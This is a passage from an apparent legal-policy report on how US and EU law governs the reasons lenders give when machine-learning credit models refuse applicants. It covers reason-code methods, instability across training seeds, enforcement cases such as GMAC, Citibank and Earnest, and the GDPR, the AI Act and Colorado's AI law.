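In the example from Shanklin and colleagues, an applicant's short credit history and high utilisation raise the score only in combination. The Wells Fargo procedure, which uses Shapley values, splits that joint penalty equally between the two factors. A lender could instead measure how far the score would fall if one factor were corrected and everything else stayed the same. The table applies both rules to this applicant and to a variation in which the score rises by 8 if either or both factors are bad.

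| Factor | Joint penalty: Shapley share | Joint penalty: fall if corrected alone | Either-or penalty: Shapley share | Either-or penalty: fall if corrected alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

With the joint penalty, the Shapley rule gives delinquency and inquiries as the two main reasons, and the correction rule gives credit history and utilisation. The two notices share no reasons, although the model, applicant and reference profile are the same. With the either-or penalty, the two rules swap reasons. The correction rule now omits credit history and utilisation, which account for more than half of the applicant's excess risk, because fixing only one of them does not lower the risk.

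It isn't obvious which notice is accurate. Shanklin and colleagues studied whether the Wells Fargo ranking could be justified, and first worked out what test of faithfulness it implies. The test switches random groups of the applicant's factors to the reference values and records how far the score falls. A notice does well if the score tends to fall further when the group contains more of the factors the notice names. Among notices of the same length, the one that names the factors with the largest Shapley values always does best.

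By that test, delinquency and inquiries are the most faithful pair of reasons in the joint-penalty case. A test based on single corrections would instead favour credit history and utilisation, but both tests compare the notice only with the model's real behaviour. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is an incomplete requirement. It requires an explanation to match the model but doesn't specify what the explanation should claim about the model. A reason code might claim that a factor accounts for a large share of the gap between the applicant and the reference, or that correcting it would help a great deal.

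Regulation B doesn't settle how to credit joint effects. It bans omitting a principal reason, but neither the regulation nor the commentary defines "principal" for joint effects. The "substantially similar" standard doesn't help either, because the two example methods have no defined result when factors lack separate scores. Shanklin and colleagues think the purposes of the notice weigh against the Shapley rule in the joint-penalty case, but they don't propose the correction rule as a replacement because of cases like the either-or penalty. That seems right. A lender could reduce the problem by combining two strongly interacting factors into one, so that both rules credit the pair with the whole joint effect, but the notice would then be less specific.

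### What the notices are for

Congress had several aims for the notices, and the choice of seed doesn't affect them all in the same way. One aim was to deter discrimination, which Shanklin and colleagues trace to the legislative history, where the theory was that lenders who must explain their decisions will be less likely to discriminate. Requiring explanations mainly targets deliberate use of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. It works only if the stated reasons reflect the model that made the decision, because a lender could otherwise hide the real basis behind an innocuous one. Requiring the reasons to match the deployed model serves this aim directly, whichever seed produced the model.

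The notices are also meant to educate consumers. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) lists helping consumers understand a decision and improve their credit status among the notices' purposes. An accurate reason shows where the applicant fell short under one model at one time. Whether it is also a useful lesson about credit in general depends on how far other models agree, and the law doesn't require the lender to find out.

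The circular also mentions correcting creditors' mistakes, and for this purpose it helps that the stated reasons match the deployed model. In the earlier example, an error in the debt-to-income entry changes the outcome under model A but not under model B, and only A's notice lists debt-to-income. The notice therefore prompts the applicant to check the entry exactly when correcting it would lead to approval. If the lender had described only what equivalent models have in common, it would have listed only inquiries, and an applicant refused by model A might never have found the error. The joint penalty remains a problem for this purpose, as in the earlier case of the misreported utilisation figure.

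The Fair Credit Reporting Act provides a partial safeguard. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA*, a guide from the Federal Reserve System, describes the Equal Credit Opportunity Act's notices as a way to make underwriting transparent, and the credit reporting law as more concerned with the underlying records. A refused applicant can get a free copy of the consumer report within 60 days and dispute anything inaccurate or incomplete in it, whether or not the notice mentioned the item. But that right doesn't cover figures that the lender took from the application form or calculated itself, and a debt-to-income ratio usually depends on such figures.

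### CFPB guidance on complex models

The CFPB first addressed machine learning in adverse action notices in a July 2020 blog post, emphasising the flexibility of the existing rules. Lenders could choose how to select reasons, did not have to explain how a factor affected the decision, and could cite factors whose link to creditworthiness was unclear to the applicant.

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) states that lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit even when their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons.

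Circular 2023-03 dealt with lenders that can identify the reasons but report them loosely. The CFPB's sample forms include a checklist of common reasons, and the CFPB concluded that a lender could not just tick the nearest one. For example, if an algorithm refused someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason, even if the lender considered profession a guide to future income. A bank that cut a customer's credit limit because of where they shopped would probably have to give more detail than "purchasing history", such as the type of establishment.

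This demand for detail makes stated reasons less stable, because narrow factors tend to change with the training seed more often than broad ones. A lender that merged income, debts and employment into "ability to repay" would send more consistent notices, but they might be too vague to comply with the law.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents listed in its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The 2020 post isn't on that list, which consists of more formal documents such as bulletins, circulars and advisory opinions.

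The withdrawn circulars were statements of policy that imposed no legal requirements of their own. They relied on the statute, the regulation and the commentary, all of which remain. The ban on ticking the closest available reason also appears in the regulation's own notes on the sample forms. Lenders and applicants lost only the CFPB's view of how these rules apply to particular cases, such as the one about profession. A lender can now dispute that view more easily, but it would still have to argue that "insufficient projected income" accurately describes a factor it scored.

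In April 2026 the CFPB published a final rule amending Regulation B. It removed the effects test, under which a practice could be unlawful because of its results, even without intent to discriminate. Shanklin and colleagues note that the rule kept the notice requirements and the ban on intentional discrimination.

### Bank supervisors in 2026

Bank regulators have differed on how closely to oversee these models. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's top regulator, said in July 2026 that banks should decide for themselves how best to use new technologies (Campbell, *Fed's Bowman*, 2026). Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr has been more cautious. In July 2023, he said that risks grow when a model is opaque, and described explainability as the degree to which a bank can understand how data and features inform its credit decisions (ABA Banking Journal, 2023).

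That definition is about the bank's understanding of the model it uses. A bank that knows exactly how every feature affects every score meets the definition fully, but could still be unable to say why it deployed that model instead of an equivalent one.

In November 2026 Barr warned that rent and employment records used in underwriting can serve as proxies that lead to unfair lending, as PYMNTS reported in *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). PYMNTS adds that a refused borrower's rights depend on how the lender got the rental history. If it came in a consumer report, the lender must name the company that supplied the report, and the borrower can dispute the record with that company. If it came directly from a landlord, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the lender only to disclose the nature of the information, and only if the borrower asks in writing.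 Either way, the lender must still give the borrower its principal reasons for the refusal.

The same month, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework to help its examiners evaluate banks' use of AI. The title is a recent executive order's term for AI. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the framework covers credit decisions and supplements banks' existing model risk management, the controls they use to catch errors in their models. Examiners are to concentrate on uses with the most serious consequences, and a bank may classify its risks by those consequences and the degree of human oversight rather than by technical sophistication.

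However, the framework sets no enforceable standards, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, also notes that recent federal guidance stopped short of rules for banks' use of AI, but argues that examiners already have tools to check that these systems operate safely.

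No rule on the content of notices addresses equivalent models, and the notice provisions of the two statutes, Regulation B's section on notices, its commentary and Circular 2023-03 do not mention retraining or training seeds. Circular 2022-03 concerned models too complex to explain, but two simple models can be equally accurate and easy to explain and still give different reasons. An OCC examiner could ask a bank how many of its notices would change under another seed, as part of an ordinary review of a model used to refuse credit. But the framework does not require the bank to have measured this, and no federal rule on notices limits the rate of change.

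## What have enforcement and supervision treated as a bad explanation?

Agencies and courts have faulted lenders for leaving out required disclosures, giving vague or false reasons, and never checking that their method of choosing reasons was accurate. None appears to have penalised a lender because an equivalent model would have given different reasons. They have compared the notice with how the lender reached its decision, or asked whether the lender had made that comparison itself.

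### Missing disclosures

A lender can break the rules by omitting a required disclosure, whatever the quality of its reasons. In *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corporation* (Politz, 1983), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled on one such omission. In September 1980, Terry Fischl applied through a New Orleans dealership for a $12,000 loan towards a $15,000 BMW. General Motors Acceptance Corporation (GMAC) ordered his credit report. Its credit supervisor, who used no scoring model, decided that Fischl's credit history was too short and showed no regular payments as large as the car would require. GMAC's form letter had a space for disclosing the use of outside information, which GMAC marked "disclosure inapplicable".

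The trial court excused the omission because nothing in the report counted against Fischl. GMAC had refused him because of what the report lacked. The appeals court disagreed, holding that the Fair Credit Reporting Act required disclosure whenever information in a report, good or bad, contributed to a refusal. The report also contained mistakes that Fischl could have corrected. It listed one of his two current jobs as a past job and a Sears account in good standing as a mere inquiry.

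When Fischl telephoned, GMAC gave him fuller reasons and the name of the credit bureau. The appeals court held that this did not make up for what the letter had left out. The training seed matters little to faults like these, because a lender must make the disclosure whatever its reasons for the decision.

### Vague reasons

GMAC's letter to Fischl gave only one reason, that "credit references are insufficient". The trial court accepted it because the government's sample checklist contained a similar phrase, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act protects lenders that follow official rules in good faith. The appeals court reversed, calling the reason misleading or, at best, too vague. A GMAC employee had conceded at trial that the phrase could cover many things. Fischl therefore couldn't tell what to improve, which records to check or whether GMAC had discriminated against him.

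The Justice Department had already acted against the same wording. Politz notes that in 1979 it obtained a consent judgment barring the retailer Montgomery Ward from citing insufficient credit references without stating how they fell short.

The appeals court could reject GMAC's phrase and still quote with approval the official view that a lender need not explain how a factor counted, because a reason like "length of residence" at least tells the applicant which factor to look at. GMAC's phrase could have meant the length of Fischl's history, the size of his past payments or something else. If one model had ranked the short history first and an equivalent model the small payments, GMAC could have sent the same letter under both, hiding the disagreement, and the court would have found it too vague either way.

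### False reasons

The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2023) against Citibank concerned store-branded and co-branded credit cards. From 2015 to 2021, employees who reviewed applications by hand looked for surnames ending in -ian or -yan, especially when the applicant's address was in or near Glendale, California. They took these as signs of Armenian origin, suspected the applicants of planning fraud, and often denied their applications. Supervisors told employees not to discuss the practice in writing or on recorded phone lines.

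The bank could not put the real reason in a notice, so employees gave false ones. In 2016 one employee asked a colleague for "some reasons I can use" and then recorded possible credit abuse as the reason for the refusal. The CFPB treated the discrimination and the false reasons as separate violations of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. It ordered the bank to set up a compliance system covering both and to analyse its manual decisions for discrimination at least once a year.

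A reason can also be false even if nobody intends to lie. The Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, a settlement with the student lender Earnest Operations, alleged that Earnest's software made some accurate reasons impossible to give. Employees who refused an applicant picked one to three reasons from a fixed drop-down menu. At various times, the menu lacked some of the educational variables that Earnest's models used, such as the applicant's degree type, the school's rank and the average loan default rate among its former students. Employees who couldn't find the right reason picked another.

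Earnest also used a model to generate reasons automatically. When that model failed to produce a specific reason, an employee had to work out why the underwriting model had refused the applicant, without being able to see how it had reached its score. The attorney general alleged that the inaccurate notices violated the federal credit law and therefore the state's ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. Earnest denied all the allegations.

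Neither authority had to calculate how much each feature contributed to a score. The CFPB relied on employees' messages. The attorney general could compare the menu with the model's inputs, since a menu that omits school rank can never produce a notice that mentions it. This kind of comparison finds only gross errors. It would miss a notice that lists the fourth-largest factor instead of the second, which is the kind of mistake flawed explanation software is more likely to make.

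### Reasons that nobody had checked

The clearest official finding on how models produce reasons comes from the CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (January 2025), which summarizes recent examinations. Examiners looked at auto lenders whose machine-learning models sometimes used more than a thousand inputs. They found that the lenders had not done enough to make sure their notices complied, including in how they selected reasons when a refusal depended on the model's score. The lenders had also not validated that their selection process gave accurate results.

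The CFPB told the lenders to test and validate the method. They changed their policies and sent in reports on their testing, which examiners were still reviewing when the summary was published. The summary does not name the lenders, and the finding may concern only one, because the CFPB always writes in the plural to protect their anonymity.

Examiners could make this finding without showing that any particular notice was wrong. They relied partly on Circular 2022-03, in which the CFPB said that lenders using after-the-fact explanation methods must be able to validate them. The CFPB withdrew that circular four months later, so a lender can now more easily argue that it need not test its method until someone finds an error.

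Earnest accepted more detailed terms. It must have methods to ensure that its credit models are interpretable and be able to check the accuracy of each reason on every notice. At least once a year, it must record the training algorithm, training data and parameters of its models and the dates each model was in use. It must keep each applicant's inputs and the model's prediction, and hand over data when the attorney general reasonably asks for it. With these records, the state could identify the model that scored an applicant, run it again and compare the result with the notice.

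The terms don't require Earnest to retrain a model and compare the reasons, although the training data and algorithm would make that possible. Using an interpretable model would not remove the problem, since models A and B in the earlier example were both simple weighted sums.

### What the lenders paid

The settlements and orders cover other violations too, so it's impossible to tell how much a bad reason costs on its own.

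| Lender | Status of the finding | Money | What the money covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GMAC, 1983 | Appeals court ruling against the lender | Left to the trial court | Vague reason and missing disclosure |
| Citibank, 2023 | Findings that the bank neither admitted nor denied | $24.5 million penalty and $1.4 million to consumers | Discrimination and false reasons |
| Auto lenders, January 2025 | Examination findings, lenders unnamed | None reported | Not applicable |
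| Earnest, July 2025 | Allegations that the lender denied | $2.5 million to the state | Inaccurate reasons, discriminatory outcomes and other alleged violations |

The CFPB announced the Citibank payments as a response to intentional discrimination, so the false reasons probably accounted for only a small part of the total. Similarly, the Massachusetts Attorney General's press release on the Earnest settlement, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), begins with unfair outcomes for non-white and non-citizen applicants and mentions inaccurate notices only briefly.

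Only the GMAC case produced a court's reading of the law. A consent order or settlement binds the parties, but no judge has decided the disputed questions, and the agency can end it early. The CFPB's *Order Terminating the Consent Order* (2025), issued in October, released Citibank less than two years after the original order and waived any alleged failure to comply with that order. By then the bank had paid the penalty and the compensation.

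### Federal enforcement since 2025

Federal oversight has shrunk sharply since the auto-lender findings. The Government Accountability Office's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (1 December 2026) reports that the CFPB closed 83% of its ongoing examinations and dismissed or withdrew 57% of its enforcement cases, saying they did not fit its new priorities. It has opened one enforcement case since setting those priorities, compared with 8 to 56 a year previously.

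The CFPB's staff fell by almost 40% between January 2025 and July 2026, through retirements and voluntary departures. In March 2026 the agency proposed a further cut, from 1,174 to 556, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *En banc D.C. Circuit denies CFPB motion to modify stay* (2026). Banking Dive reports that the plan would remove 78% of staff in the division that conducts examinations and 63% in enforcement.

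In June the federal appeals court in Washington refused to let the CFPB carry out the plan immediately, but sent the case back to the trial judge for a limited review. The judge then approved an agreement between the agency and its union to hold off on mass layoffs until the Senate confirms a permanent director (Berry, 2026, *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed*). The nominee, Brian Johnson, cleared the Senate Banking Committee in September on a party-line vote (Williams, 2026, *CFPB director-designate Brian Johnson clears Senate Banking*).

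The loss of examinations makes some faults harder to detect than others. An applicant may notice that a reason is missing or vague, as Fischl did, and can sue without help from an agency. But without an examination, nobody outside the lender can see that it never tested its method. The CFPB can still examine lenders for compliance, but they are much less likely to be examined than they were when the auto lenders received their findings.

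States can fill part of the gap. *Attorney General Raoul Announces $694 Million Multistate Settlement With Subprime Auto Lender* (Illinois Attorney General's Office, 2026) describes a settlement that attorneys general from 41 states reached with Credit Acceptance in September 2026. Credit Acceptance scores each loan by the share it expects to collect, but the allegations concerned unaffordable loans and add-on products that dealers pushed on borrowers. The Earnest settlement seems to be the only public state action of 2025 or 2026 over inaccurate reasons. The GAO also found that the CFPB had withdrawn from joint enforcement with the states and stopped taking part in multistate examinations, so a state would probably have to check a complex model without the CFPB's technologists.

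### Could someone sue over an equivalent model?

Examiners have counted the existence of equally good models against lenders when reviewing for discrimination, but not when reviewing the reasons lenders give for their decisions. The same January 2025 *Supervisory Highlights* reports that credit card lenders' models contributed to worse outcomes for Black and Hispanic applicants. CFPB staff built alternatives with the same type of algorithm and, for most of the models they reviewed, found one that appeared to reduce the disparities meaningfully while predicting about as well. They told the lenders to search for such models themselves.

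The legal basis for that approach is now in doubt, because the CFPB's April 2026 rule removed the effects test. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed in May with three other organisations, asks a court to block the rule. Even if the challenge succeeds, the approach would be hard to apply to the reasons lenders give. A less discriminatory model is better than the alternative in a way the law recognised. If models A and B differ only in the reasons they list, neither notice is better, and a court would have no basis for telling the lender which model it should have used.

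A plaintiff would therefore need to fit the complaint into an existing theory, most directly inaccuracy. Since the reasons only have to match the deployed model, the plaintiff would have to show that the notice misdescribed that model. This could happen if the lender retrained its model and then calculated the reasons from the new version, or took them from a simplified substitute model. Proving it would require the archived model, the applicant's inputs, the reference profile and the grouping of features into factors, all of which the lender holds.

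A claim of inaccuracy could more easily cover the randomness of the explanation software, which produced two entirely different lists for the refused German applicant in Hwang and colleagues' study. If a lender had committed itself to a fixed reference group, at most one of those lists could match the exact calculation. The lender might reply that each run used a different random group of reference records. That defence is weak because the commentary's approved methods use averages over defined groups of applicants. A plaintiff could argue that the software was supposed to estimate such an average and failed.

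A plaintiff who wins on this point might not recover much. In the GMAC case, the appeals court said that compensation could cover financial loss, damage to credit reputation and mental distress, and that punitive damages required something like malice or reckless disregard of the law. Fischl soon found a cheaper loan elsewhere, though the court did not think this ruled out compensation. A plaintiff who received a slightly misordered list of reasons would have to show some harm that the right list would have prevented.

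The validation theory would not require proof that any notice was wrong, but so far only examiners have used it. Its usefulness also depends on what the lender has to validate. Rerunning the explanation software on the deployed model shows whether the reasons describe that model reliably. Retraining with a new seed shows whether the reasons would change with a different model, and a lender could fail that test badly even if every notice it sent was accurate. In a private suit, a lender's failure to do any testing would matter mainly as evidence of recklessness, once the plaintiff had shown that a notice was wrong.

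Deception is the theory best suited to equivalent models, because it concerns what the lender led people to believe. Suppose an applicant refused by model A clears the debts listed in the notice and reapplies, but the lender has since switched to model B. As in the earlier example, A would now approve the applicant but B would still refuse. The first notice was accurate. To win, the plaintiff would have to prove that the lender claimed or implied that clearing the debts would lead to approval, that a reasonable applicant would have believed this, and that the claim affected what the applicant did.

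A notice that only lists principal reasons makes no such promise, and a lender that sent exactly what Regulation B requires would have a good defence. The case against it would be much stronger if it had added advice such as "address these items to qualify" while its own tests showed that the reasons often changed when it retrained the model. Implied claims can also come from marketing. The Massachusetts attorney general argued that Earnest had advertised its underwriting technology and that consumers could reasonably expect the company to use it lawfully.

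The Earnest settlement also suggests an unfairness claim that does not depend on any promise. The attorney general objected that applicants in similar financial positions sometimes got different outcomes because underwriters used their own judgment, and that Earnest had trained models on arbitrary human choices. A training seed is also arbitrary, but a single deployed model applies one formula to all its applicants. Equivalent models have also all been shown to predict default, whereas the attorney general alleged that Earnest had no firm procedure for checking whether its chosen variables did. Earnest settled, so no court ruled on whether arbitrary choices in building a credit model are themselves unfair.

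## What do European and US state rights to explanation require?

European law, like US credit law, requires an explanation of the process that produced the decision. A lender therefore has to describe the model it deployed, and can ignore equivalent models trained with other seeds. The newer rights differ mainly in how much a change of seed could alter the required explanation. A list of the data used hardly varies between seeds, but a statement of what would have changed the outcome can be true of one model and false of an equivalent one. Some of these rights already apply, Colorado's and California's will apply to lenders from 1 January 2027, and the dates in the EU's AI Act have two possible readings.

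### The GDPR and bought-in scores

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that relies solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A lender can make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if legislation authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

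Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people information they can use to contest an automated decision. On request, an organisation that makes such decisions must provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the expected consequences. This right applies whatever the outcome, whereas a US lender must give reasons only after it refuses credit or takes another unfavourable step.

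Lawyers long disagreed about whether the GDPR gave people a right to an explanation or only to some general information. In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, a paper about credit scoring, Górski (2026) points out that the GDPR mentions explanation only in recital 71, part of its preamble. Two judgments on credit scores by the Court of Justice of the European Union, the highest court on EU law, have answered much of the question.

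The first involved SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sells scores to lenders. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions. The Court disagreed in December 2023. As Górski summarises the ruling, producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. If the Court had accepted SCHUFA's argument, the agency would have owed no explanation, and the lender would have owed one it could not give, because it would not know how the agency had calculated the score.

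The ruling therefore determines whose model the explanation must describe. If a bank refuses everyone below a certain SCHUFA score, SCHUFA has to explain its own model, and every lender that buys the score relies on a model trained with the same seed. If the bank uses the score as one feature among many in its own model, the bank may have to explain that model instead.

In principle, the training seed could affect which of these situations applies. A score the bank buys is strongly correlated with features the bank already holds, such as missed payments. As with debt-to-income and income in the earlier example, the bank's model might rely heavily on the score under one seed and on missed payments under another. A court would probably look at the bank's general practice rather than the weights in its model, but the test does depend on how much the score counted.

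### A refusal over €10 a month

The second judgment is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator refused a customer known as CK a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment firm, had rated her a poor risk by automated means. The firm told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also gave her a score showing very good credit, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

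An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the firm had not explained itself properly. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the firm had done enough, although it had provided nothing further. CK challenged that decision, and the Vienna Administrative Court asked an expert what the firm should disclose. The expert's list included CK's data, the formula, the value she received for each factor and the ranges of data that receive the same value. It also included the scores the firm had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the other information.

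The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice what Article 15 requires. The Court held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using her data to reach a specific result, such as a credit profile. The explanation must be concise and intelligible. Neither a complex formula on its own nor a detailed description of every step would meet that standard. The firm also can't argue that its calculations are too complicated to explain.

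The Court held that national law may not deny access as a rule whenever a trade secret is at stake. A firm that wants to protect a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

The Court of Justice gave CK less help with verifying the explanation. The Vienna court had asked whether the information must let her determine that it was accurate, meaning that the firm had really based the decision on it. The Court of Justice answered only that she could check whether her personal data were correct, under a different part of Article 15. It did not endorse the expert's list or the twelve months of comparison scores. In practice, then, only a regulator or a judge is likely to be able to compare an explanation with the model.

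### Does the test cover models the firm could have used?

The European right to explanation almost certainly doesn't cover the choice of training seed. The Court of Justice refers to what the firm "actually applied" and to the mechanism that decided the case of the person asking, and it ties the explanation to the use of that person's data. Choosing a seed is part of training, which mostly uses other people's data, and it happens before the model receives the applicant's details.

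The Court's remarks on different data lead to the same conclusion. It said the Vienna court could find it sufficient for the firm to tell CK how far a variation in her data "would have led to a different result". Such a statement, often called a counterfactual, describes what the same model would have decided if the person's data had been different. It is more useful than a reason code because it shows how large a change would have been enough to alter the result. But it also depends on the seed, as the two models from the earlier example show. The lender refuses anyone who scores above 1.4, and the applicant scores 1.75 under both models.

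| Feature changed on its own | Change that leads to approval under A | Change that leads to approval under B |
|---|---|---|
| Debt-to-income excess | From 1 to 0.61 | None, even if it drops to zero |
| Income shortfall | None, even if it drops to zero | From 1 to 0.61 |
| Inquiries | From 1.1 to 0.4 | From 1.1 to 0.4 |

A lender that tells the applicant a debt-to-income excess of 0.61 would have led to approval is right if it deployed A and wrong if it deployed B. The Court did not specify which variations a firm should describe. A lender could mention only the inquiries. That explanation would be true under both models but would omit the largest factor under either. Regulation B forbids omitting a principal reason. The Court set no equivalent rule, but it required "relevant information", and a judge could find that a lender had withheld the most relevant part.

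The Court did compare two results for the same person when it said that the firm would have to explain the difference if its actual profiling had produced a different result from the one it had communicated to CK. That duty would arise because the firm had given CK a result that did not match the decision, so it is not a duty to explain disagreement between equivalent models. A lender that trains 100 models, deploys one and never mentions the others has communicated only one result.

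The most promising argument for a wider duty comes from official guidelines on automated decisions, which the European Data Protection Board, the group of EU data protection authorities, has endorsed. As Górski quotes them, the information should cover how an organisation built the profile it used, "including any statistics used in the analysis". A regulator could argue that this includes the fact that a random number selected the profile from many equally good ones, though nobody seems to have tried this argument. The Court cited the same guidelines, but only for the points that explanations should be simple and include concrete examples, and that they need not disclose the full algorithm.

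### Which data, or how they counted?

The Court's wording leaves some doubt about how much detail a firm must give. According to the English text of the judgment, the person must be able to understand *which* of their personal data the firm used. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release that does not bind the Court, adds that the person must also be able to understand *how* the firm used the data.

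The distinction matters when explanations vary by training seed. Models A and B use the same three features, so a lender that only had to name the data could send the same answer under both. If it had to say how the data counted, the answers would differ. This broader requirement fits the judgment better, because the Court also held that people have a right to an explanation of the decision's result, and a list of inputs would not explain why CK's credit was poor.

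National courts had earlier accepted less. Górski reports that an Amsterdam appeals court and Austria's Federal Administrative Court required only the overall weights a system gives its factors across all cases. The Advocate General in the SCHUFA case, who advised the judges, thought people should get both the overall weights and the reasons for their own result. Overall weights would probably be steadier from seed to seed, at least for boosted trees like Lin and Wang's, in which the credit limit nearly always ranked first. But a person with a high limit and several missed payments would learn little from that ranking about why they were refused.

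### The Consumer Credit Directive

According to Górski, Article 18(8) of the EU's newer consumer lending law, Directive (EU) 2023/2225, applies whenever the assessment of a consumer's creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data, even if the decision was not solely automated. A loan officer's signature at the end therefore wouldn't remove the right, and nobody has to decide how strongly the lender relied on a score.

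The consumer can then obtain a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its significance and effects on the decision. They can also give the lender their own view. Member states must apply the national laws implementing the directive from 20 November 2026, so lenders have very little experience of it. Górski expects courts to interpret the directive in light of the GDPR because the wording is so similar. The Dun & Bradstreet test would then be the starting point, and the explanation would again describe the deployed model.

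The word "risks" goes further than the GDPR, and it offers the best textual basis in any of these laws for telling an applicant about equivalent models. One risk of automated processing is that the result reflects an arbitrary choice made during training. A lender that had retrained its model ten times and found that the main reasons often changed would know about that risk, though a lender that had never measured it could hardly describe it. The provision could also be read to cover only risks to the consumer from the processing of their data, such as errors or discrimination. No court has ruled on this.

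### Article 86 of the AI Act

Annex III of the EU's AI Act lists uses of AI that the Act treats as high-risk, including assessing people's creditworthiness. Article 86 applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of such a system. A person who considers that the decision has seriously harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can demand an explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken".

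The system's role, for example whether it refuses applicants outright or only advises an officer, does not depend on the seed, so it is the same under models A and B. The main elements of the decision would differ if "main elements" means the factors that counted most, as it probably does.

Article 86(3) also makes the right a fallback that applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide it. Górski's conclusion that Article 86 never applies to credit scoring, because the Consumer Credit Directive already covers the subject, seems too broad. The directive does not cover mortgages, and Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR guarantees its information only for solely automated decisions. If an officer refuses a mortgage after considering a model's score along with much else, the applicant might have only Article 86 to rely on.

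### Does Article 86 apply yet?

Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, claims that Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, but that the duties to keep records that could support an explanation have not yet begun. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, supports the second claim. It postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the duties on technical documentation and logging, until 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. The preamble attributes the postponement to delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities.

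The first claim is harder to assess. The consolidated text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* gives 2 August 2026 as the general starting date and does not list Article 86 among the exceptions. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives the same date but predates the amendment. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that the amendment did not change the dates of duties it did not address.

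But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rule for classifying them is in Section 1, one of the postponed parts. One could reply that Article 86 refers to systems "listed in Annex III", which anyone can read without the classification rule. However, AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, says without qualification that the rules for Annex III systems apply from 2 December 2027. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) likewise lists credit assessment among the uses with a later deadline.

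Article 111(2) presents a bigger obstacle. If a high-risk system was in service before the relevant part of Chapter III applies, the whole AI Act binds its operators only if the system undergoes "significant changes in their designs" from that date. If that date is 2 December 2027 for credit models, every model lenders use today predates it. On a literal reading, then, Article 86 doesn't currently bind any private lender. Alternatively, the exemption itself might start only in December 2027. Applicants would then have gained a right in August 2026 that most of them would lose sixteen months later, which legislators are unlikely to have intended. Lenders run by public authorities, and systems intended for such authorities, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

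Mahale is right that no provision expressly postpones Article 86, but an applicant who relied on it against a bank today would have a weak case. No court appears to have decided the question.

The exemption could also last a long time for a lender that retrains its model regularly. Under the preamble to the amendment, the grace period continues as long as a system's design stays the same. Retraining with a new seed, on the same data and with the same settings, probably leaves the design unchanged, so the lender could replace model A with model B, send some applicants different reasons and still count as operating the same system.

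The delay in record-keeping matters more for Article 86 than for the GDPR, because data protection authorities can already demand any information they need for their work under the GDPR. But authorities can't obtain records that a lender never kept, and if the lender has deleted the model, an explanation of a 2026 loan refusal may be impossible to check in 2028.

### Colorado and California

Colorado's amended AI law starts on 1 January 2027. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that banks must clearly disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers, show customers all the data that AI used to deny a loan or a new account, and provide a way to correct mistakes. Colorado's Department of Law has also adopted rules for the law. *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that these rules extend the law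 to decisions about existing accounts and set out when a company can decline a customer's request for human review.

Of these rights, the right to see the data depends least on the training seed. The disclosure would be the same under models A and B, listing the applicant's debt-to-income ratio, income and inquiries. The applicant could therefore find the mistaken debt-to-income entry under either model, even though only A's notice would have listed that ratio.

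Correcting the entry would still help only under A. Applicants also can't tell from the data which entries are worth disputing. To know that, they need the principal reasons, which federal law continues to require in Colorado as elsewhere.

The extension to existing accounts covers people who may have nothing to correct, like the customer in the earlier example whose credit limit fell only because the bank retrained its model. Human review would be the only part of the law likely to help them, provided the rules did not let the company refuse it.

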